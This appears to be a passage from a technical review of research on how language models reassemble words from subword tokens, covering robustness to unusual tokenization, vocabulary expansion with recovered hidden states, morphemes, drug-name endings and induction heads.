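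Comparing questions within a single model would be more convincing than comparing models, because its size, training and design would be constant. One could check whether the model fails more often on questions whose key words the lens doesn't find in the early layers. The questions would still differ in difficulty, so the analysis should include only those the model answers correctly with canonical tokenization.

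### The same word recovery, very different answers

Zheng and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with base models, which have only learned to continue text, and found a case where the two recognize words about equally well but differ greatly in what they write. When a base model received a request as single characters, its response was mostly nonsense, such as "I aam glade tio hear". At most 31.7% of the words it wrote were on a list of the 10,000 most common English words.

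The researchers then asked both versions of Llama 3.1-8B to repeat single words with unfamiliar tokenization and correct any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. So the base model could identify almost all the words, at least in this simple task.

Zheng and colleagues also showed the models a misspelled word with normal tokenization and a correctly spelled word with unfamiliar tokenization, and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%; guessing would score 50%. The researchers conclude that both versions treat unusual tokenization like a series of spelling mistakes. A base model continues the text in the same style, including the mistakes, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the request is written.

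One experiment tested this explanation by training a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on instructions and responses. After normal instruction training, common words made up 78.6% of its output. Removing the markers that separate the request from the response reduced that share to 7.0%. Keeping the markers but replacing the requests with the first part of an ordinary response reduced it to 18.1%. The model therefore needed to learn that the request and the response are separate pieces of text, written by different parties.

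Word recovery therefore can't fully explain robustness. A model may need to recover words to understand the request, but it also has to avoid imitating what looks like bad spelling. Avoiding imitation matters less on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, so it probably doesn't explain the contrast between Qwen and Llama on ARC-Easy. Yang and colleagues' three main models are all instruction-tuned. Measuring the recovery score in their base versions would show whether instruction tuning changes word recovery or only what the model does afterwards.

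*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* gives another reason to think general habits matter. Fine-tuning a model on English text with varied tokenization also made it more robust in other languages. English examples can't teach a model which characters form a particular Thai word, so the model must have learned something more general, such as how to combine unfamiliar pieces or how to disregard how a text is split.

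### When separate characters help

Models don't always do worse when their input is split into single characters. Zheng and colleagues chose tasks where spelling or the exact characters might matter and gave them to Llama 3.1-8B both as single characters and as the usual tokens.

| Task | Canonical tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words whose initials spell a given string | 49.7% | 57.4% |
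| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |

The model counts the r's in "strawberry" more accurately when each r has its own position. Recovering the whole word doesn't give it the count, because it would still have to work out the spelling from its knowledge of the word. The improvement suggests that the model uses the separate characters directly.

The code task requires the model both to follow the details of the program and to understand the descriptions, which are ordinary English sentences. The model does better even though every word in those sentences is split into pieces. But Llama 3.1-8B lost 21.5 points on ARC-Easy under the same tokenization, so how much split words hurt performance depends a great deal on what the model has to do with them.

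## Can a model read and write a word as one vector instead of several fragments?

If the hidden state at a word's last fragment represents the word, a developer should be able to store it as a new vocabulary entry. The tokenizer would then produce one token for "northeastern" instead of four. Kaplan and colleagues added thousands of these entries to Llama 2-7B, and the model predicted text almost as accurately as before. But their method includes some training, and other methods give good results without using the last fragment's hidden state.

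A vocabulary entry needs two vectors, an input embedding for reading the word and an output embedding for predicting it. With only an input embedding, a model can read the word as one token but still has to write it in fragments.

### From a hidden state to a vocabulary entry

Kaplan and colleagues create an entry in three steps:

1. Run the model on the word and apply Patchscopes to the last fragment's hidden state after every layer. Keep the state from the earliest layer at which the model can repeat the word. If no layer works, leave the word out.
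2. Convert this state into an input embedding and an output embedding.
3. Correct all the new embeddings in a short training run.

The second step needs a rule for converting states into embeddings. The researchers derive it from the existing vocabulary, where they have both. They run every token $t$ through the model on its own, record its hidden state $h_\ell(t)$ after layer $\ell$, and look for the matrix $T$ that brings these states closest to the tokens' embeddings $e_t$:

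$$T = \arg\min_{T} \sum_{t} \lVert T h_\ell(t) - e_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } T^\top T = I$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The condition lets $T$ rotate or mirror the whole set of vectors but not stretch or bend it. Solving the problem is like turning one map of a country on top of another of the same scale until the cities line up.

For example, suppose the vectors have two numbers, "cat" has the hidden state (1, 0) and the embedding (0, 1), and "dog" has the hidden state (0, 1) and the embedding (−1, 0). A quarter turn maps each hidden state exactly to its embedding. If the hidden state for "northeastern" is (0.6, 0.8), the same turn gives it the embedding (−0.8, 0.6). Since a rotation can't change a vector's length, the researchers also scale the result to the typical size of existing embeddings. They fit one rotation for input embeddings and another for output embeddings.

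The rotation is fitted without any multi-token words, so it can work for "northeastern" only if the hidden state at "astern" has much the same form as the hidden states of single-token words at that layer.

In the third step, the researchers train two matrices $A$ and $B$, which start at zero and apply to all new words alike. If $\hat{e}$ and $\hat{u}$ are the converted vectors, the final embeddings are

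$$e = \hat{e} + A\hat{e}, \qquad u = \hat{u} + B\hat{u}$$

Kaplan and colleagues call the method "finetuning-free" because the model's own parameters stay frozen, but the two matrices it trains contain about 34 million parameters. The paper gives the amount of training text as 20 million tokens in one place and as 10,000 sequences of 512 tokens, about 5 million, in another. Training takes up to 30 minutes on one GPU.

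### Results on Llama 2-7B

The researchers added words from three kinds of text and measured how often the model's most likely next token was correct. For comparison, they built a second expanded model in the same way, except that they averaged the embeddings of each word's fragments.

| Text | Words added | Original model | Averaged fragments | Recovered vectors | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
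| WikiText-103 | 10,100 | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% | 10.5% |
| PubMed | 5,400 | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 700 | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% | 14.5% |

With the recovered vectors, accuracy falls by at most 0.6 points. The true loss could be smaller, because the original model's accuracy may be measured on every fragment, including easy ones such as "astern" after "n", "ort" and "he", which the expanded model no longer has to predict.

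The savings are probably overstated, because the researchers took the new words from the test texts. A vocabulary chosen in advance would miss many of the rare words in a new text.

The overall accuracy also doesn't show how well the expanded model writes the new words. When one of these words came next in WikiText-103, the model's first choice was the new token in 17.1% of cases and the word's old first fragment in another 11.3%. The original model chose that fragment in 32.2% of cases, but this is easier because a fragment such as "n" can begin many other words. In Arabic, the expanded model chose the new token in 40.2% of cases and the old first fragment in only 1.2%.

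Averaging did worse at writing, with 7.1% in WikiText-103 and 11.7% in Arabic. There is a mathematical reason for this. The score of an averaged output embedding is the average of its fragments' scores:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i \cdot h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u_i \cdot h) \le \max_i\, (u_i \cdot h)$$

If a new token's vector is the plain average of its fragments' vectors, the token can't outscore all of its fragments until training changes that vector. For example, if the fragments of "northeastern" score 9, 2, 1 and 4, the new token scores 4, below the 9 for "n". The recovered vectors don't have this limit.

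### Languages with the most fragments

Vocabulary expansion matters most for languages that need many tokens. *Defragmenting Language Models* compares 111 languages by running Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokenizer on translations of the same text. Odia, a language of eastern India, takes 9.8 tokens for each English token. Burmese takes 9.0, Gujarati 6.8, Hindi 4.5 and Vietnamese 1.4.

Almost all of the languages use between 0.9 and 1.3 characters for every English one, so the texts themselves aren't much longer. The paper attributes the difference mainly to tokenizer training data, most of which is in Latin script. Qwen3 officially supports Odia and Burmese, yet both take more tokens than Māori, which it doesn't support and which takes only 2.3 tokens per English token. Speakers of the affected languages pay more for the same request and wait longer for the answer.

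The study tested Kaplan and colleagues' method separately in each of fourteen languages. It took the new words from a training text rather than the test text, and used only those that occurred at least five times. In the larger training text, only 97 multi-token words qualified in English, compared with 4,253 in Odia and 9,895 in Amharic. A newer tokenizer therefore leaves little to gain in English.

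Unlike Kaplan and colleagues' work, the study trained each new embedding individually. It compared four starting points for the same new words: recovered vectors, averaged fragments, random vectors, and the FOCUS method, which combines the embeddings of existing tokens that are similar to the new word according to a separate set of word vectors. On topic classification and reading comprehension, recovered vectors did best in most languages with non-Latin scripts, by around 20 points in several.

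Averaging did best in languages with Latin script, possibly because their words split into longer fragments, which carry more meaning. An average of "low" and "er" keeps some of the meaning of "lower", whereas an average of single letters or bytes keeps very little and is the same for "on" and "no". Recovered vectors also did poorly in languages that the model doesn't support.

Patchscopes is useful for choosing words as well as for making their embeddings. The usual method is to choose frequent sequences by continuing BPE. For the same saving in tokens, words that could be read with Patchscopes harmed the model's answers less than words chosen by frequency, even when both sets of embeddings started as averages. Choosing by frequency could save more tokens, but it lowered topic classification scores in Odia by as much as 60 points. Part of the benefit therefore comes from choosing words the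 model can already assemble, regardless of their starting embeddings.

### Adding parts of words

Adding only whole words limits the savings, because a small text contains few words that occur often. *Defragmenting Language Models* therefore proposes FragMend, which also adds parts of words, because models often combine fragments into a longer part before assembling the whole word. For example, when "Layla" was split into L, ay and la, Patchscopes could decode "Lay" at the second fragment and the whole name at the third.

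FragMend applies Patchscopes to every run of neighbouring fragments within a word. The same run can occur in several words and so have several hidden states. FragMend uses the state that Patchscopes could read at the earliest layer, but gives priority to states from the run standing alone as a word, such as the word "cat" over the "cat" in "caterpillar".

Short additions can make the tokenization worse, because the tokenizer looks for new entries before it applies its old merges. For example, if it splits "development" into deve, lop and ment, adding "elop" may change the split to de, v, elop and ment, which is one token more. FragMend therefore leaves out parts of fewer than three characters. This filter raised reading comprehension in Gujarati from 55.0% to 68.2%.

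With a training text of only 1,000 passages, FragMend added two to three times as many entries as the whole-word method. In some low-resource languages, such as Burmese, it saved up to three times as many tokens. The paper calls the loss of accuracy modest, but the size of the loss depends on the task.

| Language | Topic: original | Topic: whole words | Topic: FragMend | Reading: original | Reading: whole words | Reading: FragMend |
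|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 85.8 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 93.9 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Hindi | 85.3 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 |
| Gujarati | 82.8 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 68.9 |
| Burmese | 81.9 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 |
| Odia | 86.0 | 82.3 | 78.5 | 81.9 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

In topic classification, FragMend scores less than four points below adding whole words in these languages. In reading comprehension, the gap is 10 points in Odia and 11 in Burmese. FragMend also scores 19 points below the original model in Odia, on a test where guessing would score 25. A few recognizable words may be enough to identify a text's topic, but a question about a passage can depend on any word in it.

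### Do models write with the new entries?

The model often still writes new vocabulary entries as fragments. The study had an expanded Qwen3 model translate from English, then re-tokenized its translations with the expanded tokenizer. If the model had used the new entries wherever possible, its Hindi translations would have needed 37.6% fewer tokens than with the original tokenizer, but it saved only 12.4%. In most of the languages tested, the model achieved less than half of the possible saving.

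This limits the gain in speed. Translating a passage into Odia took 17.2 seconds instead of 19.9, or 13% less time. In Persian and Amharic, the model became only 3 to 4% faster.

Recovered vectors also lose most of their advantage in translation. When translations were scored on similarity to a human translation, averaging did slightly better than recovered vectors in four of six languages. In Odia, one of the four, averaging scored 36.9, recovered vectors 35.6, and the original model 38.0. In Hindi and Gujarati, the difference between averaging and recovered vectors was only 0.1. The paper cautions that these scores penalize correct translations that use synonyms.

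Averaging may do relatively well here because the model uses the new tokens less often. A token with an averaged output embedding can't initially score higher than its highest-scoring fragment, and a short training run may not fully change this. The model would then keep writing words as it did before the expansion, which preserves quality but saves few tokens. Counting the new tokens in both sets of translations would test this explanation.

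### Methods that don't use the recovered vector

A word can work as one token even if nobody has read it from the last fragment. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, look at the effect that a word has on the text after it. Take "palatable", split into pal, at and able. They run the frozen model on short texts containing the word and record the hidden states at later positions. They then replace the three fragments with a single vector $e$ and adjust it until the later states match as closely as possible:

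$$\min_{e}\ \text{average of } \lVert H_e(i) - H(j) \rVert^2$$

Here $H(j)$ is the last-layer state of a later token in the original run, and $H_e(i)$ is the state of the same token in the run with the new vector. The positions $i$ and $j$ differ because the new version is shorter. Each word needs at most 25 texts of 50 tokens, and one GPU can process 2,500 words in under ten minutes.

Eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters scored 66.5% on average on biomedical questions with the original tokenization. When each new word got a single vector instead, the score fell to 60.8% if that vector was the mean of the fragments' embeddings and to 64.6% if it came from Token Distillation. Token Distillation therefore recovered two thirds of what averaging lost. Training the new embeddings to predict the next token gave 63.0%.

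The result shows that a single input vector can replace several fragments fairly well. But the optimization could find such a vector even if the model normally left the information spread over the word's fragments. The method also can't produce output embeddings, because the original model never predicts "palatable" as one token, so there is no single-token prediction to imitate.

Developers still use averaging when they can train the model for much longer. Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Initialization Loss*, compared more than 20 ways to set the starting vectors for 25,600 new Hindi tokens in Nemotron-3-Nano. None of the methods used Nemotron's own hidden states. After 50 training steps, or about 420 million tokens, the model's prediction error (loss) was 2.81 with averaged fragments, 3.28 with the best version of FOCUS, and 5.53 with vectors close to the average of the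 whole vocabulary.

They improved averaging slightly by treating the input and output embeddings differently. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so their average is usually too short. For example, the average of (3, 0) and (0, 3) is (1.5, 1.5), which has a length of 2.1 instead of 3. Stretching the input embeddings to the usual length for Hindi tokens helped, but also stretching the output embeddings sharply increased the initial error. The best version left the output embeddings unstretched and gave longer fragments more weight in them, which reduced the error to 2.72.

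Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, initialized the embeddings of about 62,000 new tokens as plain averages in a model from Liquid AI. They call the average a sensible starting point and don't claim that it is the model's internal representation of a token. Before any training, the model's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 44.7 to 38.9. Training only the new embeddings on 600 billion tokens raised it to 43.7, and training the whole model on another 400 billion raised it to 48.3. Some of the final gain probably comes from the extra training rather than the new vocabulary.

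They also found that doubling the vocabulary made each token 7 to 9% slower to produce, because the model has to score every vocabulary entry each time it writes a token. They estimate that Hindi text would still appear about 2.2 times as fast, because it needs far fewer tokens, but that English would be 6 to 9% slower.

Developers don't always need so much text. *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs* (Yamaguchi, Villavicencio and Aletras, 2024) reports competitive performance with about 30,000 sentences in the new language.

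### How much could the later training explain?

Training alone can't explain Kaplan and colleagues' result, because the version that started from averaged fragment vectors was trained the same way and did worse. Averages are an especially weak starting point in Arabic, though. Llama 2's small vocabulary probably splits most Arabic words into single letters, so their averages all mix the same few dozen vectors. Two words with the same letters in a different order would then have the same average, and the correction matrices couldn't separate them. The recovered vectors could do better just because they are different for each word, even if they contained little of its meaning.

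The correction is also less restricted in Arabic, where there are only 700 new words. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can map up to 4,096 independent vectors to any targets, so training could in principle give each word whatever embedding worked best, regardless of the vector it started from. It can't do this for the 10,100 words from WikiText-103, so the smaller advantage there (51.9% against 47.3%) is better evidence that the recovered vectors themselves contain useful information about the words.

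*Defragmenting Language Models* adds stronger evidence because it compares recovered vectors with random ones, which also differ for every word. Although each embedding could change independently during the short training, the recovered vectors still did better in most languages with non-Latin scripts. They must therefore contain something that the random vectors lack and that the training didn't supply.

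More training might supply what a new word's starting vector lacks. Joshi and colleagues found that the ranking of their methods for setting these vectors could change within the first 50 training steps, and that the differences between the best methods shrank as training continued. After about 50 billion tokens, their expanded model scored 63.8% on a Hindi knowledge test, compared with 63.6% for the original model, even though the expanded model's new vectors had started as averages. Recovered vectors are therefore most useful when training is short, and a good result after long training is weak evidence that the starting vectors were good.

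Two further tests could isolate what the recovered vectors contribute. One is to leave $A$ and $B$ at zero and measure accuracy before any correction. The other is to give each new word a different word's recovered vector and then train as usual, so that the vectors keep their typical length and general direction but no longer match their words. Accuracy would fall if the benefit came from what each vector contains about its own word, and stay the same if it came from these general properties.

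## Are words the units in which the model computes?

Words are one unit in which language models compute, but probably not the only one. Parts of words, multiword names and single tokens also have their own effects, and which of them matters depends on the task.

### The argument for words

The case for words has four premises:

1. A single hidden state, at the last fragment, identifies the whole word.
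2. This state forms in the early layers, so most of the network can work with it.
3. The later layers use it.
4. The later layers no longer need the separate fragments.

To judge the argument, one needs a definition of "unit" that an experiment can check. A reasonable one is that a word is a unit of computation if the later layers treat the hidden state at its last fragment as interchangeable with the state of the same word given as one token. For "table", an experimenter would run the same text with ta|ble and with the single token, and exchange the two states after some layer. The model's predictions should stay nearly the same:

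$$P(\text{continuation} \mid h_{\text{split}}) \approx P(\text{continuation} \mid h_{\text{whole}})$$

The experimenter would also have to stop later positions from attending to "ta", because otherwise the model could still be using the fragments separately.

Existing experiments cover parts of this test. Most English words can be read from one state in Llama 2-7B, but that state may differ from the one a single token would produce. The evidence for the timing is stronger, at least in models with rotary position encoding, where most of the information reaches the last fragment within the first few layers. Later layers also seem to use the word, since Llama 2-7B named far fewer capitals after Kaplan and colleagues removed the outputs that carried the country's name.

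Whether a model still needs the fragments depends on the task. They matter less for a word's meaning than for its exact form. Kaplan and colleagues replaced the fragments in the input with new vocabulary entries made from the recovered states, and Llama 2-7B still predicted English text almost as well after a short training run. But Phi-2 wrote out far more names correctly when it had the original text as well as the hidden state, and Llama 3.1-8B counts letters better when it receives the letters separately.

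Words also act as units to varying degrees. When Busigin and Pinter split words artificially, their best splits usually led to the same most likely next token as the intact word, and their worst usually did not. The same word can give either result depending on where it is cut.

The test can confirm that words are units, but even a perfect result wouldn't rule out smaller or larger ones. The single token "unhappy" could have a hidden state with separate parts for "un" and "happy", and a split version that reproduced this state exactly would still pass. The test can't be applied to multi-word names or phrases, because BPE never merges across a space and they therefore have no single token to compare with.

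### Parts of words that form on the way

*Defragmenting Language Models* reports that models often assemble a word from left to right. For "Layla", split into "L", "ay" and "la", Patchscopes decoded "Lay" after the first layer but the whole name only at the fifth. The study found the same pattern in several languages, including Gujarati, and concluded that parts of words serve as intermediate units.

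The order is partly unavoidable. At "ay" the model has received only "Lay", so any longer part of the name is still incomplete. The scoring rule is also lenient, because it counts a part as recovered if the model's output begins with it. If the model wrote out a state as "Layer" or "Layout", that would count as a success for "Lay", even though the model had predicted a longer word.

The model could also form "Lay" without using it to form "Layla". The last fragment can attend directly to L and ay, and could do so without using whatever the model had combined at the second position. Busigin and Pinter found that replacing the hidden states at the middle fragments made the final word worse, which suggests that these states do contribute to it. They are one of several routes by which information from the earlier fragments can reach the last one.

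### Do morphemes have a special status?

Linguists call the smallest meaningful parts of a word morphemes. "Unhelpful" has three: un, help and ful. If models computed with morphemes, they should handle a word better when its fragments match its morphemes.

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested whether a word's vector resembles the sum of its pieces' vectors. They collected 3,432 English words that can be either one token or two, such as "limit", which can be split into "li" and "mit". They ran each word and each of its pieces separately through six models, then added the pieces' hidden states. They used 2,745 of the words to fit a rotation from these sums to the hidden states of the whole words. For each of the other 687, they checked whether the rotated sum was closest to the correct word.

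Addition worked better than multiplication or taking the difference. It also worked better for words made of several morphemes, such as "prepared" and "hotpot", than for words with only one, such as "progress". But Peng and colleagues cut the words at random positions, so "numeric" might become num|eric, numer|ic or n|umeric. The advantage therefore can't come only from cuts between morphemes. Comparing different cuts of the same word would isolate the effect of where the cut falls. A cut between morphemes doesn't guarantee success, since the model reconstructs Busigin and Pinter's examples advance|d and show|n badly.

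The models also differed. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sums matched the words well through most of the network. In Qwen2.5 and Falcon the match worsened in later layers, and in Llama 3 and 3.1 it disappeared almost immediately after the embeddings. When both pieces went into the model together, so that attention could combine them, Llama's middle layers matched the words well too. Llama may rely more on memorized combinations, or it may combine pieces nonlinearly. Because so much of the research on detokenization uses Llama models, these differences are a reason not to assume that every model builds words the same way.

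There is little sign of morphemes at the start of the network. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), the embedding tables of six models, from 135 million to 671 billion parameters, mainly group typographic variants of the same word. In a small GPT-2 model trained for the study, the first two layers didn't group words by morphology either, although the paper warns that larger models might. Morphological information is easy to find later in the network. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) describes a comparison of mT5, which reads subword tokens, with ByT5, which reads bytes. Linear classifiers could read morphological features from both models as well as more complex classifiers could. This shows that the features are available, but not that the models use them.

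### Drug names with a real ending

The best evidence that models use a part of a word comes from medicine. Many drug names have standard endings, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, took 653 real drugs and replaced the stem, the ending or both with invented material. For ampicillin, the four versions could look like this:

| Name | Stem | Ending | Probability of the right answer |
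|---|---|---|---|
| ampicillin | real | real | $p_{RR}$ |
| dimicillin | invented | real | $p_{NR}$ |
| ampiglimto | real | invented | $p_{RN}$ |
| dimiglimto | invented | invented | $p_{NN}$ |

In one task, the model chose the drug's definition from four options. The total effect of the name is $p_{RR} - p_{NN}$, and it has three parts:

$$\underbrace{p_{NR} - p_{NN}}_{\text{ending alone}} \; + \; \underbrace{p_{RN} - p_{NN}}_{\text{stem alone}} \; + \; \underbrace{p_{RR} - p_{NR} - p_{RN} + p_{NN}}_{\text{combination}}$$

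The last part is calculated in the same way as the non-linear excess that the Google DeepMind team used on athletes' names, but for answers instead of neurons.

For OLMo-3-7B, the ending contributed most for 120 drugs, the combination for 115 and the stem for 11. For 384 drugs, the model didn't reliably distinguish the real name from an invented one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ending contributed most for 206 drugs and the combination for 157. The balance changed when the models answered questions about whether a drug works for a condition. In OLMo, the combination then contributed most for 172 drugs and the ending for 80. The ending is often enough to identify the type of drug, but answering whether a drug works for a condition requires knowledge of that particular drug.

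Mo and colleagues also patched hidden states into the run with the fully invented name. States from names like dimicillin had a strong effect at the last token of the name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the end of the prompt in later layers. These states had nearly the same effect as states from the real name for drugs in the ending group, but a smaller effect for drugs in the combination group. How much a drug depended on its ending was not significantly related to how the tokenizer split its name, so the effect isn't simply a result of some endings having their own token.

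The figures for combinations are harder to interpret, because probabilities can't rise above 1 or fall below 0. Suppose the odds of the right answer are 1 to 100 for a fully invented name, and each real part multiplies them by 20, whatever the other part is. The odds are then 1 to 5 with one real part and 4 to 1 with both, so the probability rises from 1% to 17% to 80%. By the formula, the combination accounts for 60% of the effect and each part for only 20%, although the two parts contribute independently. Using the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability would remove this problem.

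The results for endings are more secure, since dimicillin doesn't exist and the model can't have learned anything about it as a whole word. But they may not extend to ordinary words, because the World Health Organization standardizes drug endings. A drug's ending therefore predicts its type more reliably than "-er" predicts the meaning of an English noun.

### Names and phrases as larger units

Names show many of the same signs as words. In their work on token erasure, Feucht and colleagues saw the same early drop at the ends of both. They also cite Geva and colleagues (2023), who found that when models recall facts, their early layers collect information about a name at its last token, a step they call subject enrichment. In "Space Needle", for example, the last token would come to represent the tower and its location.

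This is stronger evidence for a unit than being able to read the name's tokens from one state. Facts about the Space Needle don't belong to "Space" or to "Needle", so the model must have combined the words before it could add the facts. But a model could also gather facts at the last word of an unfamiliar description, such as "the tallest tower in Seattle", so finding facts there doesn't show that the model had stored the phrase as an entry.

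The erasure method also picked out sequences that wouldn't appear in a dictionary. In text from the Pile, one of the ten highest-scoring sequences for Llama 2-7B was a line of 72 equals signs, which takes eight tokens. It scored 0.713, almost as much as "storm". "Processing elements" scored 0.600. The score has known biases, but a line of equals signs is a plausible unit for a model trained on many plain-text documents that use such lines to separate sections.

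Some linguists similarly argue that people store frequent phrases whole, even when they could work them out from the parts. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on phrases such as "pick up", in which people reacted faster to moderately frequent phrases than to either rare or very frequent ones. The paper takes this as a sign that people represent very common phrases as wholes.

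Finding a similar sign inside a model is difficult, because a network can represent a combination separately without needing to store it. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words in grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They split the average hidden state for word $i$ in class $c$ into four parts:

$$M(i,c) = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

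Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha$ is the part due to the word whatever its class, $\beta$ is the part due to the class, and $\gamma$ is the part specific to the combination of the two. In all six pretrained models tested, $\gamma$ was present and grew across the layers.

The researchers had first tried the method on small networks trained on artificial languages. In some of these languages, the combinations carried no information of their own. On those languages, networks that could only add their inputs had no $\gamma$, as the mathematics requires. But among networks with a non-linear step, the researchers detected $\gamma$ in 45% of runs, when errors alone should produce about 5%. It was tiny, with a median of 0.56% of the representation in the widest networks. A component specific to "Neil Young" would therefore be weak evidence of a stored entry unless it was much larger than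 the component for an ordinary phrase such as "tall man".

### Copying by word and by token

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues found attention heads that copy whole words or names from earlier in a text, which they call concept induction heads, and others that copy one token at a time, which they call token induction heads.

To find them, they built texts that contain the same random tokens twice, each time followed by a name or word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into w, ax and wing. The second copy stops after w. In a comparison text, they replaced the whole first half with other random tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They then took one head's output from the original run, at the last random token before the second w, and inserted it at the same place in the comparison run.

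A head that copies only the next token should make "w" more likely. The researchers instead measured whether "ax" became more likely one position later, averaging the effect over 1,024 names. If it did, the head had probably carried information about more of the word than its first token. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens throughout and measured the effect on the next token.

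The two groups of top heads overlapped little in the Llama models and somewhat more in OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Heads with high scores for words did not tend to have high scores for tokens in any of the four models. The two groups also attend to different tokens. When Llama 2-7B is about to copy "windowpane" (window, p, ane), its token induction heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while its concept induction heads attend to "ane", where a representation of the whole word should be.

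The effect of a single head is very small. The strongest concept induction head in Llama 2-7B raised the probability of the later token by an average of only 0.0011, which was still about ten times as much as the next strongest. Removing many heads at once gives better evidence. The researchers gave the model a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete, and replaced the outputs of the top heads with their average outputs. The results for Llama 2-7B were:

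| Second list | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, copied | fails | little change |
| English words, copied | little change | little change |
| Translations, synonyms or antonyms | little change | much worse |

The model can copy English words by either route alone. With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama 3-8B was asked to copy a short Python program. It preserved what the program does but rewrote its loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way of writing the same thing.

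Not every model separates the routes so clearly. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept induction heads also made the model worse at copying random tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token induction heads made the model worse at translation. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. Training the same model on different amounts of text would test this.

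The list tasks count an answer as correct if its first token is right, so they don't show that a concept induction head carries every fragment of a word. They may also distinguish meaning from form more than they distinguish words from tokens. When the researchers repeated the experiment with single-token words, the two groups of heads still had different effects, though the difference was less clear. In another experiment, they copied the outputs of 80 concept induction heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation of "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese translation of another word. The model then tended to write the Chinese word for "child". These heads therefore copy something closer to a meaning than to a particular word. The attention to "ane" is better evidence about the size of the unit, because it shows that the heads look for this meaning at the end of the whole word.

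### Two kinds of information in one hidden state

The two matrices in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, one for a word's meaning and one for its form, come from these same heads. Each head has a matrix $V_h$ that extracts information from a hidden state and a matrix $O_h$ that prepares it for the residual stream. Adding up the products for the top 80 concept induction heads gives one matrix that extracts what these heads usually copy:

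$$L_{\text{concept}} = \sum_{h} O_h V_h$$

The token matrix is the same sum for the token induction heads. On analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, the nearest word was correct 80% of the time with the concept matrix and 47% of the time with raw hidden states. The candidates were only the words in the same task, not the entire vocabulary, which makes the choice easier.

Plural nouns worked with both matrices, since "cows" differs from "cow" in meaning as well as spelling. Plural verb forms, such as "searches", worked only with the token matrix. Limiting either matrix to 256 of its 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy. Each kind of information therefore needs only a small part of the hidden state, although the two parts may share some directions.

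These results make a unit harder to define, because different heads read different parts of the same state. The states of a split word and its intact version could be interchangeable for a concept induction head but not for a token induction head. Experimenters should therefore test interchangeability separately for translation, where meaning matters most, and for exact copying.

### Turning words back into tokens

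A model can't write a word in one step unless the word has its own token. To write "northeastern", Llama 2 must output "n" and then, at the next position, "ort". That position starts from the embedding of "n", a token that could begin thousands of words. To continue correctly, the model has to retrieve the whole word from an earlier position or work it out again from the context.

The patching experiment with "waxwing" shows that the earlier position can help predict later parts of a word. When the researchers changed a head's output just before w, the probability of ax rose one step later. Some information about the rest of the word must have passed from one position to the next, which we would not expect if the head only predicted the next token.

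Elhage and colleagues found a neuron near the output that makes "rag" more likely after "st", which suggests how the last step might work. Such a neuron need not represent the whole word, because after "st" a weak preference for words like "straggler" could be enough. Nobody has yet traced the whole process, from the intended word through each fragment the model writes, for a large set of words.

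Words can be the model's units only in a limited sense, because the model is trained to predict tokens and must do so at every position, whatever units its middle layers use. If it represented only the word, and not how many of the word's fragments it had already written, it would repeat or skip some of them.

### Models that choose their own segments

Some newer designs have no fixed list of subword tokens. The Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net read bytes and group them into longer segments, which a larger network processes. The Byte Latent Transformer starts a new segment where the next byte is hard for a small model to predict. H-Net learns where to place its boundaries while it learns to predict text.

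Boundaries based on predictability should often fall near the beginnings of English words, because the first letter of a word is usually harder to guess than the last. After "northeas", for example, the rest of "northeastern" is easy to guess. But the segments needn't match words exactly. "States" is easy to guess after "United", so one segment could extend across the space, and a rare surname could be split into several segments.

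Even if the boundaries matched words perfectly, this would mainly show that words are convenient places to divide a text. The larger network could still combine segments into names or keep information about parts of a segment. Researchers would need to run the same tests inside these models, such as checking whether information about the Space Needle accumulates at the last segment of its name.

### Which account fits best?

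The claim that words are the only units fits the experiments on meaning in English fairly well, but it doesn't explain the effect of "-cillin" in a made-up word or the separate heads that copy tokens. It also depends on a definition of "word" that works poorly for German and not at all for Chinese.

A broader account is that the units are whatever sequences recur often enough in the training text, including words, names, endings and even lines of equals signs. This fits the finding that models recover frequent names more reliably than rare ones. It also fits the drug experiment, where the share of the combination rose with the drug's frequency in OLMo's training data, although the rank correlations were only 0.17 and 0.19.

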